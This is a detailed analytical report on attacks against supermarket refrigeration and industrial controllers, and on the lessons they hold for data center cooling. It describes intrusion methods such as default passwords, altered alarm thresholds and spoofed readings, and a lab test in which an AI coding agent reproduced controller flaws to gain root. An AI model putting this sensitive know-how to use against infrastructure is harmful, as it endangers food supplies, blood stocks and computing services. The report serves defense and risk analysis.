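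On October 12 the French government's computer emergency team told owners to disconnect the Danfoss controllers from the internet or restrict who could reach them. IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026) lists the steps needed beyond correcting the temperature if an intruder had been inside, including a factory reset, new passwords, a review of user accounts and a complete reconfiguration.

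### The second wave and the blood service

In the early hours of November 2, attackers hit at least seven large supermarket chains, along with butchers and small grocers, according to the Censys analysis *European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026). The attacks hit more than 100 stores in total, far fewer than in October, according to *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026).

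In *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*, gHale (2026) named seven targeted countries, including Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. A few days later, in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, Martin (2026) counted at least 11. Martin included British meat suppliers, although DomainTools Investigations describes the British cases as attempted intrusions.

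The same night, attackers reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the French cybersecurity company Sekoia, reports that they set the target temperature above the boiling point of water. The controllers apparently had no sensible upper limit. Staff intervened in time, and DomainTools Investigations credits independent monitoring with saving the stored products. A separate thermometer with its own alarm keeps working even if an intruder changes the controller's alarms.

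### Who carried out the attacks

On November 9, French authorities attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that has also attacked PLCs at US water utilities. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, and Paris prosecutors requested international arrest warrants. Iran routinely denies such operations, and its mission to the United Nations did not respond to Reuters.

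The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber gave four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers' infrastructure had also scanned Schneider Electric equipment around the same time, using Modbus techniques that the authorities associate with the unit.
- The attackers used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices that the unit habitually uses.
- CyberbanNews, an outlet that the authorities link to the unit, publicized the attack on October 13.
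- The infrastructure contained traces of Farsi, the main language of Iran.

The shared infrastructure is the strongest of this evidence. The rest is weaker because many other people use FOFA, the attack was already in the news by October 13, and another group could have planted the Farsi. DomainTools Investigations points out that nobody outside the French government has verified the evidence, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the authorities reached their conclusion. The authorities may well have unpublished intelligence.

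Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed responsibility in a video on November 4. They said they had manipulated the controllers' existing functions without malware, but the press had already reported the details they gave. Sekoia rejected the claim, partly because the passwords the groups released looked like a collection other criminals had stolen earlier, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026).

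Romania's cybersecurity director also doubted that a state was involved, because the attacks were technically unsophisticated. That is weak evidence, since a state unit has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. But Romania was hit only in the second wave, which the French attribution doesn't cover. Sekoia saw the same methods in both waves, but different attackers could have copied them by November and carried out the second. *Don't bother patching*, a blog post from the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, reports that the first public exploits for the Danfoss controllers appeared within 48 hours of the French attack.

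The risk to other owners of cooling equipment depends on whether the attackers were copycats or a state unit. Copycats with a published exploit can reach only exposed devices, while a state unit could put more effort into a better-protected target. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) suggests some preparation.

### Why it worked

Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems directly connected to the internet worldwide on October 11, about 1,700 of them in France, according to IntelFusions. Roughly half of the French systems had gone offline by the following afternoon, which Sekoia attributes to owners disconnecting them.

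Censys reported slightly higher figures, with 2,991 exposed systems, including 1,825 in France. By October 14, the French count had fallen to 537. The share of systems running fixed firmware barely changed, so owners were disconnecting the controllers rather than updating them. Outside France, the count fell only from 1,166 to 966, so most of those systems stayed online.

Both totals could be too high, since Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* warns of inflated counts and honeypots. If each of the 700 French sites had one Danfoss controller, the attackers reached about 40% of the exposed systems in one night. The true share could be higher or lower, because some victims used other brands and some sites may have several controllers.

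Old firmware made many of the controllers easier to break into. *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes flaws in the Danfoss AK-SM 800A, including a command injection flaw and a hidden login that let an attacker bypass the normal one. Claroty, where Zaltzman works, showed that an attacker could combine the two to disable cooling while falsifying the temperature readings. Danfoss had fixed the flaws in March and August 2025, but 74% of the exposed systems in France still ran older versions at the time of the attack.

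Nobody has confirmed that the October attackers used these flaws. DomainTools Investigations assesses that default passwords were to blame. Sekoia set up decoy controllers after the first wave and saw outsiders try common passwords on them. During the second wave, someone also tried to exploit a previously unknown flaw on the decoys, apparently as a first step toward taking over an administrator's account.

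The new flaw suggests that updates alone would not have protected everyone. Midnight Blue researcher Carlo Meijer then examined the latest Danfoss firmware by hand and, in less than an hour, found six more flaws that could let an attacker take over a controller without logging in. Midnight Blue concluded that owners should focus on taking controllers off the internet rather than on patching. That is the right priority, but owners who can't disconnect a controller yet would still benefit from an update that blocks the published exploits.

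Owners often have practical reasons for leaving these systems online. Midnight Blue mentions service contracts and insurance conditions that require remote access, as well as shortages of maintenance staff. A VPN would preserve that access, and Danfoss recommends a firewall and secure remote access.

Once inside, the attackers needed little knowledge of refrigeration. *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* (Doriane, 2026) explains that the management software lets an operator adjust setpoints, review alarms and change other settings remotely. The attackers used these ordinary functions, so their commands looked much like a technician's. They also altered the alarm thresholds, which kept maintenance staff from noticing for hours, according to IntelFusions.

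### What US agencies advised

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies published a fact sheet on the threat. They warned that attackers could shorten the life of equipment, create fire hazards or prevent operators from seeing current temperatures. A CISA official said every organization that depends on refrigeration should assume it could be a target, according to Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026).

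IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) summarizes the advice. Owners should:

- take control panels off the internet and put any necessary remote access behind a firewall;
- separate the controllers from business networks and allow only approved devices to make changes;
- replace default passwords, update firmware and retire unsupported models;
- keep logs and tested offline backups;
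- set reasonable limits on setpoints for the equipment downstream of the controllers, with an alert for any deviation.

The limits on setpoints would help even against an intruder with a valid password, but only if the intruder cannot change them, for example because they are set in a separate thermostat wired to cut the power.

### An AI agent reproduces the Danfoss flaws

On October 13, with the French attack still in the news, Claroty published an experiment on how quickly an AI agent could reproduce the three Danfoss flaws it had already disclosed. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. The agent received analysis tools, the flaws' public identifiers and classes, and the controller's firmware, which anyone could download from Danfoss's website. It did not receive Claroty's own research.

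The agent reproduced two of the flaws but confidently followed a wrong approach to the third, the login bypass. The researchers redirected it and gave it a better tool for analyzing compiled software. It then reproduced the bypass and combined it with another flaw to take full control of a controller in the lab. The whole process took about 28 minutes and cost about $6 in AI usage.

The researchers already knew the correct answer, so they could tell immediately that the agent had gone wrong. An attacker without that knowledge might have lost hours on the mistake. The agent also knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and Zaltzman describes only one product and one successful attempt. The test ended when the agent took over the controller, so it provides no evidence about what the agent could have done to a refrigeration system.

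Still, the experiment shows that turning a public notice about this kind of device into a working attack now takes little skilled labor. Zaltzman calls the model relatively modest, and a stronger one might have needed less help. Sekoia had a similar experience with another model, GLM 5.3. It gave the model firmware from Danfoss's website and the attack request a decoy had recorded, and the model confirmed within minutes what the new flaw allowed.

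These controllers were easy targets even without AI, as Meijer's hour of manual work shows. Faster attack development would have made little difference to owners who had left their controllers unpatched for more than a year. It matters more to those who normally update within weeks, including data center operators who wait for a maintenance window to update cooling controllers.

### How data center cooling compares

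Supermarkets and data centers buy some of their controls from the same industry. Danfoss sells food retailers system managers that coordinate heating and air conditioning as well as refrigeration. Armis found ten flaws in Copeland controllers that also run air conditioning and lighting, according to Cooling Post. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t* reports 23 more in Copeland's XWEB Pro platform, 21 of them high severity, which Copeland fixed with new firmware.

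The closest link to data centers is Trane's Tracer SC+, the cooling controller described earlier, which Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* covers together with the other two makers' products. The controllers have similar weaknesses, but the sites around them differ considerably:

| | Supermarket refrigeration | Data center cooling |
|---|---|---|
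| Remote maintenance | Common, sometimes required by contract | Common for chillers and other large machines |
| Direct internet exposure | About 1,700 Danfoss systems in France, by Sekoia's count | 1 of 3,695 cooling devices in Claroty's survey |
| Staff at night | Often none | Usually on site or on call |
| Spare cooling | Usually little | Usually at least one spare unit |
| Source of the heat | Defrost heaters | The servers |
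| Likely loss | Spoiled food and occasional fires | Interrupted computing and possibly damaged hardware |

Defrost heating is the part of the French attack that applies least to data centers. Chilled-water coils and CDUs normally run well above freezing, so they don't need defrost heaters. Some computer-room air conditioners have electric heaters for humidity control, but an attacker would hardly need them, because the servers already produce heat and the attacker only has to stop the equipment that removes it. The 15 fires are therefore poor evidence that an attack on data center cooling would start a fire.

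A data center has less time to respond to a loss of cooling, because the chips in a dense AI rack heat up quickly once the coolant stops, while food in a closed freezer can stay cold for hours. However, servers measure their own temperatures and can shut down before they are damaged and restart later, whereas thawed food has to be thrown away. The servers' sensors could do for a data hall what the independent monitoring did for the blood service, provided that their alarms reach staff without passing through the BMS.

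Spare chillers would help only if they didn't share a controller or a password with the ones an intruder had reached. Recovery could also be harder than in a supermarket, which can empty its freezers while a technician resets the controller. A data center would have to reset its cooling controls while the servers were running, or move the computing elsewhere first.

The attackers could hit hundreds of sites in one night because the controllers were directly exposed to the internet. Claroty's survey found that such exposure is rare in large data centers, but a break-in at a contractor that maintains cooling for many of them could still have a similar reach.

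## Whether attack tools built for industrial plants would work in a data center

The attackers who spoiled food in French supermarkets used the controllers' ordinary functions. Other groups have written software to attack industrial equipment, and security companies warn that it could work in any sector with similar controllers. Whether it would work in a data center depends on what the software can do and what its user would still have to find out.

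### What a toolkit supplies

An industrial attack toolkit finds controllers on a network and uses their own protocols to send them commands or new programs. PIPEDREAM, which US agencies disclosed in April 2022, is one example. According to CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022), it has separate tools for Schneider Electric PLCs, Omron PLCs and servers that use OPC UA, a protocol for exchanging data between industrial systems. The tools can scan for devices, guess passwords, upload malicious code and change parameters. They can also crash a Schneider PLC, leaving it unusable until someone restarts and reconfigures it. The console imitates the target device's interface, so less skilled attackers could carry out attacks that would otherwise require more skill.

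The toolkit works only after the attacker has entered the OT network, and it provides no information about the physical process. If it finds a PLC that stores 200 values, the attacker may be able to overwrite any of them, but a value of 45 could be a pump speed, a temperature or a count of past alarms. To learn which, the attacker needs the PLC's program, the site's drawings or an engineer who knows the plant. The attacker also has to know how the rest of the plant will respond when the value changes.

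PIPEDREAM's developers designed it for reuse. CISA warned that the tool's Modbus functions may work on other manufacturers' devices, and that its password guessing may work on other controllers that use CODESYS, a programming system built into many brands of PLC. Dragos (2022), which sells industrial security products, said the tool could affect hundreds of other devices.

The OPC Foundation, which maintains OPC UA, disputed part of the official account. Its *CISA Alert (AA22-103A)* (2022) explains that the PIPEDREAM toolkit logs in to OPC UA servers with passwords obtained elsewhere and uses the protocol as intended, rather than breaking in, so correctly configured security greatly reduces the risk. Dragos' *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* states with high confidence that nobody had yet used the toolkit for destruction. Its effect on a working plant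 is therefore unknown.

### FrostyGoop and the heating outage in Lviv

FrostyGoop is much simpler. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes it as a Windows program that can read values from a Modbus device and write new ones. The attacker lists the targets and values in a separate file. Modbus as commonly used doesn't authenticate commands, so the program doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

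On the night of January 22, 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands to the heating controllers of a district energy company in Lviv, Ukraine. The controllers began reporting false measurements, the system ran incorrectly, and customers lost their heating in freezing weather. Graham and colleagues at Dragos write that the company heated more than 600 apartment buildings and needed almost two days to recover. In The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, Ukraine's security service described a much smaller outage of more than 600 "households".

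Dragos assessed that FrostyGoop was used in Lviv. Its analysts had found the program with a file containing the address of an ENCO controller, the same make as those in Lviv.

The attackers may have entered through a router nine months earlier. They did not try to destroy the controllers, but they also replaced the firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring used at the site, so the operators could no longer monitor the equipment. To do this, the attackers needed knowledge that is not built into FrostyGoop.

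Lviv is the closest of these cases to data center cooling. Graham and colleagues report that engineers also use ENCO controllers in ventilation systems. A cooling controller that acts on false readings could cool too little unless independent sensors revealed the error.

### TRITON and the safety system

In 2017 attackers installed malware called TRITON in the safety system of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. TRITON worked on one model of Schneider's Triconex controller, running a small range of firmware versions. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators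 then found the malware.

ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of TRITON, which it calls HatMan, points out that a correctly functioning process keeps working when its safety system is degraded. To cause harm, the attackers would also have had to make the process unsafe. *HatMan* concludes that the attackers had significant knowledge of Triconex controllers and had spent a long time developing the malware.

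The FBI warns that someone could design an attack like TRITON against other safety systems. TRITON itself is of little use elsewhere, so each product would require new development. A data center's protections are likely to be spread across chillers, UPS units, breakers and servers from different makers, so one TRITON-like tool would probably disable only some of them.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

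On December 29, 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, the attackers entered the wind and solar sites through firewalls that allowed remote access without a second login factor. They then used default passwords on much of the equipment inside.

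The attackers corrupted the software of remote terminal units, which connect a substation to the grid operator, and disabled protection relays in two cases. They also wiped some of the operators' computers and made communication devices unreachable. Some of the terminal units could check that new firmware was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on. The grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

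The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers ran a wiper, a program that destroys data, on more than 100 of its computers, but security software stopped the overwriting.

They got further at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed the attack in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped several Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time.

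The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both sites. They studied the plant's network for about a week but failed to connect to some of its motor drives, most likely because they missed a detail of how the drives were set up.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska links the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Berserk Bear, while Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group, which it calls ELECTRUM. The attackers did much of the damage with default passwords and ordinary administration functions, so a data center with the same weaknesses could be vulnerable even if no toolkit supports its equipment.

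### The April 2026 warning about US controllers

On April 7, 2026, US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting PLCs connected to the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, advisory AA26-097A) originally covered Rockwell Automation controllers, and a July 22 update added Schneider and Siemens. The advisory includes local governments, water utilities and energy organizations among the victims but does not mention data centers. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

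The hackers connected to the PLCs using the manufacturers' programming software, running on rented servers. They copied the PLCs' project files, which contain the control program and its settings, and altered or deleted parts of the program. At one victim, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The hackers' changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone.

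These hackers did not need a tool like TRITON because the protections they disabled were code in the ordinary PLC. The stolen project files also gave them some of the site knowledge that a toolkit lacks. Such a file can show an engineer what the stored values mean, where the limits are and which alarms would sound.

The agencies recommend taking PLCs off the internet and keeping any physical mode switch in the "run" position, which prevents remote changes to the program. Staff should first check that the program is genuine, because the switch would also lock in a malicious one. The July update suggests private mobile networks as one way to isolate modems, but the attackers in Poland moved through one. CERT Polska advises treating these networks as untrusted and blocking direct connections between the devices on them.

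### Which equipment data centers share

Modbus is the best-documented overlap between industrial plants and data centers. Claroty's survey, described earlier, found that Modbus and BACnet are widely used in UPS units and BMS devices. Most other overlaps are inferred from the kind of equipment a data center needs.

| Protocol or equipment | Where it appears in these cases | Presence in data centers | Basis |
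|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | PIPEDREAM, FrostyGoop, scans in Poland, US PLC attacks | Common in power and building equipment | Documented |
| BACnet | No function in PIPEDREAM, FrostyGoop or TRITON | Common in building controls | Documented, but no match |
| Schneider, Siemens and Rockwell PLCs | PIPEDREAM (Schneider), Poland (Siemens), US PLC attacks (all three) | Likely in some switchgear and cooling plants | Inferred |
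| Other controllers using CODESYS | Possible PIPEDREAM targets | Likely in some cooling equipment | Inferred |
| OPC UA servers | PIPEDREAM | Possible links between facility systems | Inferred |
| Omron PLCs | PIPEDREAM | Possible, but extent unknown | Inferred |
| ENCO heating controllers | Lviv | Similar functions in ventilation; no known use in data centers | Inferred |
| Protection relays | Poland (Hitachi) | Relays are standard in substations; the affected model may not be | Type documented, model inferred |
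| Triconex safety controllers | TRITON | No known use | No established match |

A documented protocol match between a tool and a piece of equipment shows only that the two could exchange messages. FrostyGoop could write to a Modbus device in a cooling plant, but its user would still have to choose the value and know what it controlled. The tools' lack of BACnet functions is weak protection, because BACnet is a published standard and its common form is as open as Modbus. Adding BACnet to a toolkit should be much easier than reproducing the undocumented protocol that TRITON used.

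### How much of an attack would carry over

The argument that attacks would transfer easily is that many sites are set up alike. Dragos notes that standard configurations let attackers repeat the same attack at many energy sites, and CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites. If a company builds ten data halls to the same design, an attacker who works out what the controllers do in one hall has probably learned most of what they need to attack the other nine.

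The opposing case is that an attack's physical effects depend on the details of each site. Dragos also argues that to affect operations, the attackers in Poland would have needed to know particular sites better or have access to many more at once. The wind farms kept generating without the terminal units, and staff at the smaller heat plant had backups ready. A data center would normally also have spare cooling units and staff on call.

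Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different goals. Stopping controllers takes little knowledge of the process, as the shutdown of the Polish turbine showed. Destroying a large machine takes much more. The public accounts of these cases describe no ruined turbine or boiler, although the Polish attackers did ruin some controllers. Stuxnet did destroy machinery, but its makers knew one plant in detail.

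An attempt to interrupt a data center is therefore more likely to succeed than an attempt to destroy its cooling plant. How bad the interruption is depends on what the pumps, fans and chillers do when their controller stops. The hall may stay cool while staff restore the controls if the equipment keeps running at its last speed, but the servers lose cooling at once if it stops. Operators can find out which happens by switching off a controller during a planned test.

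Recovery could still be slow if an attack ruins the controllers. Even with spare pumps, an operator without spare controllers and clean copies of their programs might have to run the plant by hand for days.

### Whether AI makes up for a shortage of experts

Cyberattacks have rarely caused broad, lasting disruption. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, attributes this to attackers' difficulty in predicting the effects of their operations, working within complex secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI will increase the risk mainly by easing the shortage of experts, especially through agents that can pursue a goal with some autonomy.

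TRITON fits this argument well because developing it took a long time and rare knowledge of one product. AI can now do some of that work quickly. For example, an agent reproduced the Danfoss flaws in about half an hour. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, another RAND study (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's earlier study, people had struggled even with AI assistance, which gave them no statistically significant advantage. Newer models have appeared since April, so the later study may already understate what a novice can do.

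A shortage of skilled hackers was probably not the main obstacle in the attacks in Poland and on US controllers, because default passwords and exposed devices made entry easy. However, CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturing company in Poland. The code seemed designed to overwrite files faster than usual but was much slower in practice, and the attackers apparently didn't notice or didn't care.

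AI could matter more in learning about each site. An agent could read stolen project files, manuals and drawings and work out what each controller does. The attackers spent about a week studying the smaller Polish heat plant. At that rate, one team would need about 20 weeks to study 20 data centers one after another, but 20 agents working in parallel could finish in about a week if the attackers already had a way into every site. This would make it easier to disrupt many sites at once, which is closer to the strategic effect Sulmeyer has in mind.

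Predicting physical effects is harder to automate. Claroty's agent could test its attack on a controller in the laboratory, but an attacker can rarely rehearse on a victim's cooling plant without setting off alarms or causing a shutdown, as TRITON did. Stolen drawings may be out of date, and they won't show that a technician left a pump in manual mode last week. An agent could simulate the plant from those drawings, but the simulation would have the same errors. In the near term, AI is therefore more likely to help attackers interrupt several data centers at once than to help them reliably destroy the equipment in one.

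## What accidental cooling failures at cloud data centers show

No attacker is publicly known to have shut down the cooling of a large data center, but accidents have done so several times. The operators' explanations are the best evidence of how long an attack would keep a data hall offline and what it would break. The best-documented failures were at an Amazon site in Tokyo in 2019 and a Microsoft site in Sydney in 2023. A third, at CyrusOne's data center near Chicago in 2025, halted trading on major futures markets, but CyrusOne has explained it only briefly.

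### AWS Tokyo, 2019: two safeguards with one weak point

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one does not spread. On August 23, 2019, part of one Tokyo zone overheated.

The cooling control system ran on several host computers so that it could survive the loss of one. According to AWS's official summary, copied in bloggerblog0's *東京(AP-NORTHEAST-1)リージョンでのAmazonEC2およびAmazonEBSサービスイベントの概要、2019年8月23日* (2020), the system was switching away from one host just before the failure. To give the new host current information, the system exchanged data with the chillers, fans and temperature sensors. A bug in an outside supplier's code made this exchange excessive, and the control system stopped responding.

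AWS had designed the cooling equipment to run at maximum if the control system failed, until the control system returned. This worked in most of the data center, but in a small part the cooling shut down instead. Staff then tried "purge" mode, which bypasses the control system and quickly blows out hot air, but that failed too. Both safeguards depended on the PLCs in the air handlers, and some of those PLCs had also stopped responding.

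The customer-side times below come from Serverworks' *2019年8月23日 13時頃に発生した AWS東京リージョンの障害に関してのご報告* (2019), a report by a company that manages AWS systems for its clients.

| Japan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:36 | Overheated servers start to shut down |
| About 12:50 | Serverworks' monitoring detects failures |
| 13:18 | AWS posts its first public notice |
| 14:27 | AWS announces that it has found the cause |
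| 15:21 | Cooling returns |
| 18:30 | Most affected servers and storage have recovered |

Without the control system, staff had "minimum visibility" into the state of the cooling. They had to inspect and reset each affected machine by hand, and only then discovered the unresponsive PLCs. Some virtual servers and storage volumes never recovered because the underlying hardware had failed, and AWS does not say how many.

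Afterward AWS disabled the type of host switch that had triggered the bug and trained staff to recognize and reset the fault. It also began changing the air handlers so that purge mode bypasses the PLCs. That change would also help during an attack, because purge mode would still work if an intruder had disabled a PLC.

### Azure Sydney, 2023: chillers that staff reached too late

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Sydney zone of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The grid voltage sagged, and chillers at several data centers shut down. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, according to Microsoft's review, which DCD's *Staffing levels* quotes. Technicians had to go up to the roofs and restart them one at a time.

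Two of the data halls shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. They needed only four, so they could have lost any three. The sag stopped all five running units at once. Technicians reached those five last, and by then the water in their loop was so hot that an interlock in the chillers blocked the restart to protect them from damage.

The table combines times from Microsoft and from Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). The sag occurred in the early evening, Sydney time.

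| UTC time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage sags |
| 08:43 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring alerts the storage and database teams |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | Staff start to shut down the remaining equipment in both halls |
| 12:12 | Chillers run again |
| 13:30 | Hall temperatures return to normal |
| 15:10 | All equipment has power |
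| 22:40 | Most services have recovered |
| September 3, 20:00 | The last services recover |

The chillers were out for three and a half hours, but full recovery took more than four days. Most of that time was spent restoring access to data. So many storage machines had shut down or had components "fried" that every copy of some customers' data was offline, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*. After the storage returned, a group of servers hosting more than 250,000 databases failed. No permanent loss of data was reported.

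Microsoft blamed a staff shortage in its first review and temporarily raised its night team from three technicians to seven. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, later said that other people were on site but only three were available to reset chillers. Microsoft concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat. It changed its emergency procedure to put those chillers first and updated the software so that the chillers restart on their own.

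John Booth, a data center consultant, told DCD that the sag should have triggered the backup generators. But generators start too slowly to keep chillers running through a sag, so a reliable automatic restart addresses the problem more directly.

### CyrusOne, 2025: spare cooling and a missed procedure

CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, houses the trading systems of CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. On November 28, 2025, trading stopped for about 11 hours after several cooling units failed. A CyrusOne spokesperson told Bloomberg that on-site staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Bloomberg, via Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded, presumably because ice blocked the flow of water.

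The site had two more cooling units than it needed, according to *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025). The spares did not help, presumably because the missed procedure affected many units on the same cold night. CyrusOne restored the cooling and then installed more backup capacity (Dey, 2025, *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports*). The company has not reported any damaged servers or lost data.

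Particle.news' *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*, a news summary, reports that CME also had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because early information suggested a short outage. This needs confirmation from a stronger source. If this is right, underestimating the repair time prolonged the disruption, and an attacker could cause the same mistake by concealing the extent of a fault.

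The CyrusOne failure is otherwise the least useful of the three for judging an attack, because it involved an undrained cooling tower, which an attacker could not cause over a network.

### More chillers stopped by power disturbances in 2026

Several failures in 2026 resembled the one in Sydney. On July 15, some Google services in the europe-west4-a zone, in the Netherlands, went down for 14 hours and 55 minutes after the cooling failed. Google Cloud (2026) traced the outage to a 3-millisecond drop in the utility's voltage and to a utility breaker that then opened.

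On August 13, storm-related grid disturbances affected several chillers at a Phoenix data center, according to Botcrawl's *RadiusDC Phoenix Outage Caused by Major Cooling Failure*. Civo (2026), a cloud company with servers there, told customers about the problem at 12:56 UTC, and a third chiller did not return until about nine hours later. Staff then had to check equipment in person before turning it on. Kalyan's *US west region outage due to facility cooling loss* reports that another tenant, Blacksmith, lost the use of about 2,400 servers and could not recover them directly through its remote management systems.

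The public explanations of these two failures are less complete than those for Tokyo and Sydney, but they show that a brief electrical disturbance can disable several chillers at once with no sign of an intruder.

### How much an attacker could reproduce

A hall heats up in the same way whether a bug, a storm or an intruder stops its chillers, so the accidents are good evidence of what a successful attack on a similar hall would cause: a few hours without cooling, several hours to several days before all services return, and a small amount of ruined hardware. They are a poor guide to AI halls with liquid cooling, which can overheat much faster. They also can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because an attacker must first gain access.

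An intruder could do some things that a bug can't. In Tokyo, most of the cooling went to maximum as designed, because only some of the PLCs had stopped responding. Someone who could command all the PLCs might stop that cooling too. An intruder could also stop the chillers each time staff restarted them, until staff disconnected the equipment from the network. Delay did much of the harm in Sydney, because once the water was hot enough, the chillers' own protection kept them off.

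An attacker could also time the attack for a hot afternoon, a holiday with few technicians on site, or an important trading day. If technicians have to attend to each machine in person, their number and the distance they have to cover limit how fast the site recovers. Recovery is even slower if they can't get in. When air handlers failed at an AWS site in Frankfurt, staff could not go in to fix them because the fire suppression system had gone off, according to DCD's *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff, block access*.

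These accidents don't show how staff would respond to false readings. An intruder could delay the response by replaying normal temperatures, as Stuxnet replayed normal readings at Natanz. In Tokyo the staff lost most of their information about the cooling, but they knew they had lost it. In Sydney, the storage and database teams received their first alerts almost two hours after the sag, but technicians had been working on the chillers in the meantime. If false readings had hidden the failure from the technicians, nobody might have gone to the roof during those two hours. The servers' own temperature sensors would eventually have revealed the problem.

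Those sensors also limit the damage. In both Tokyo and Sydney, many servers turned themselves off when they got too hot, and Microsoft's staff shut down the rest. An intruder who took over the cooling controls would not automatically control this protection, and would have to attack the servers too in order to destroy most of them. But a protective shutdown is enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt computing.

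These accidents are a limited blueprint for an attack, mainly because the operators have changed the equipment. AWS disabled the failover that set off its bug, and Microsoft changed how its chillers restart. An attacker would have to find a new weakness at either company, as well as a way in. Other operators may still have the old weaknesses. AWS's summary does not name the supplier of the faulty code, so the supplier's other customers could not learn from it that their own cooling was at risk. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told DCD he had been involved in a similar incident, in which backup equipment failed to take over and the water quickly became too hot for the chillers to start.

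### The claim that Sydney looked like a cyberattack

Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security* calls the Sydney failure "a likely cyber-physical incident". Its author, Michael Schumacher, is a sales executive, and the article promotes monitoring of what equipment physically does. He argues that if an attacker had changed how the chillers respond to voltage fluctuations, "the result would have been identical", and that so many chillers were unlikely to fail together by chance.

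Joe Weiss had made a more cautious version of the argument two weeks after the outage, in Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023). He called the failure a "cyber incident", but his definition includes accidental failures of electronic communication between machines, and he left open whether anyone had caused this one deliberately. To argue that an accident was improbable, he listed the chances of a voltage dip, a chiller failure and five missing start signals, and called the combined chance "extremely, extremely low".

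This reasoning works only if the chillers fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of not restarting after a sag. Five independent chillers would all fail to restart in 0.1⁵ of sags, or one in 100,000. But if all five have the same software fault, and it appears in 10% of sags, they will all fail in one sag out of ten. According to Microsoft's first review, which Weiss used, the pumps had not received a run signal from the chillers. A shared defect in the chillers would explain the missing signals without any coincidence.

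Microsoft's later review weakens the argument further. Thirteen chillers across several data centers failed to restart, not just five in one place. The final five stayed off for the additional reason that technicians reached them last, and by then the water had become too hot.

An accident is by far the more likely explanation for the failure. Schumacher is right that tampering could have produced the same outcome. If an accident and an attack would look the same, the way the failure looked isn't evidence for either, so we have to judge by how common each one is. Storms have stopped chillers repeatedly, while no attack on a data center's chillers is publicly known.

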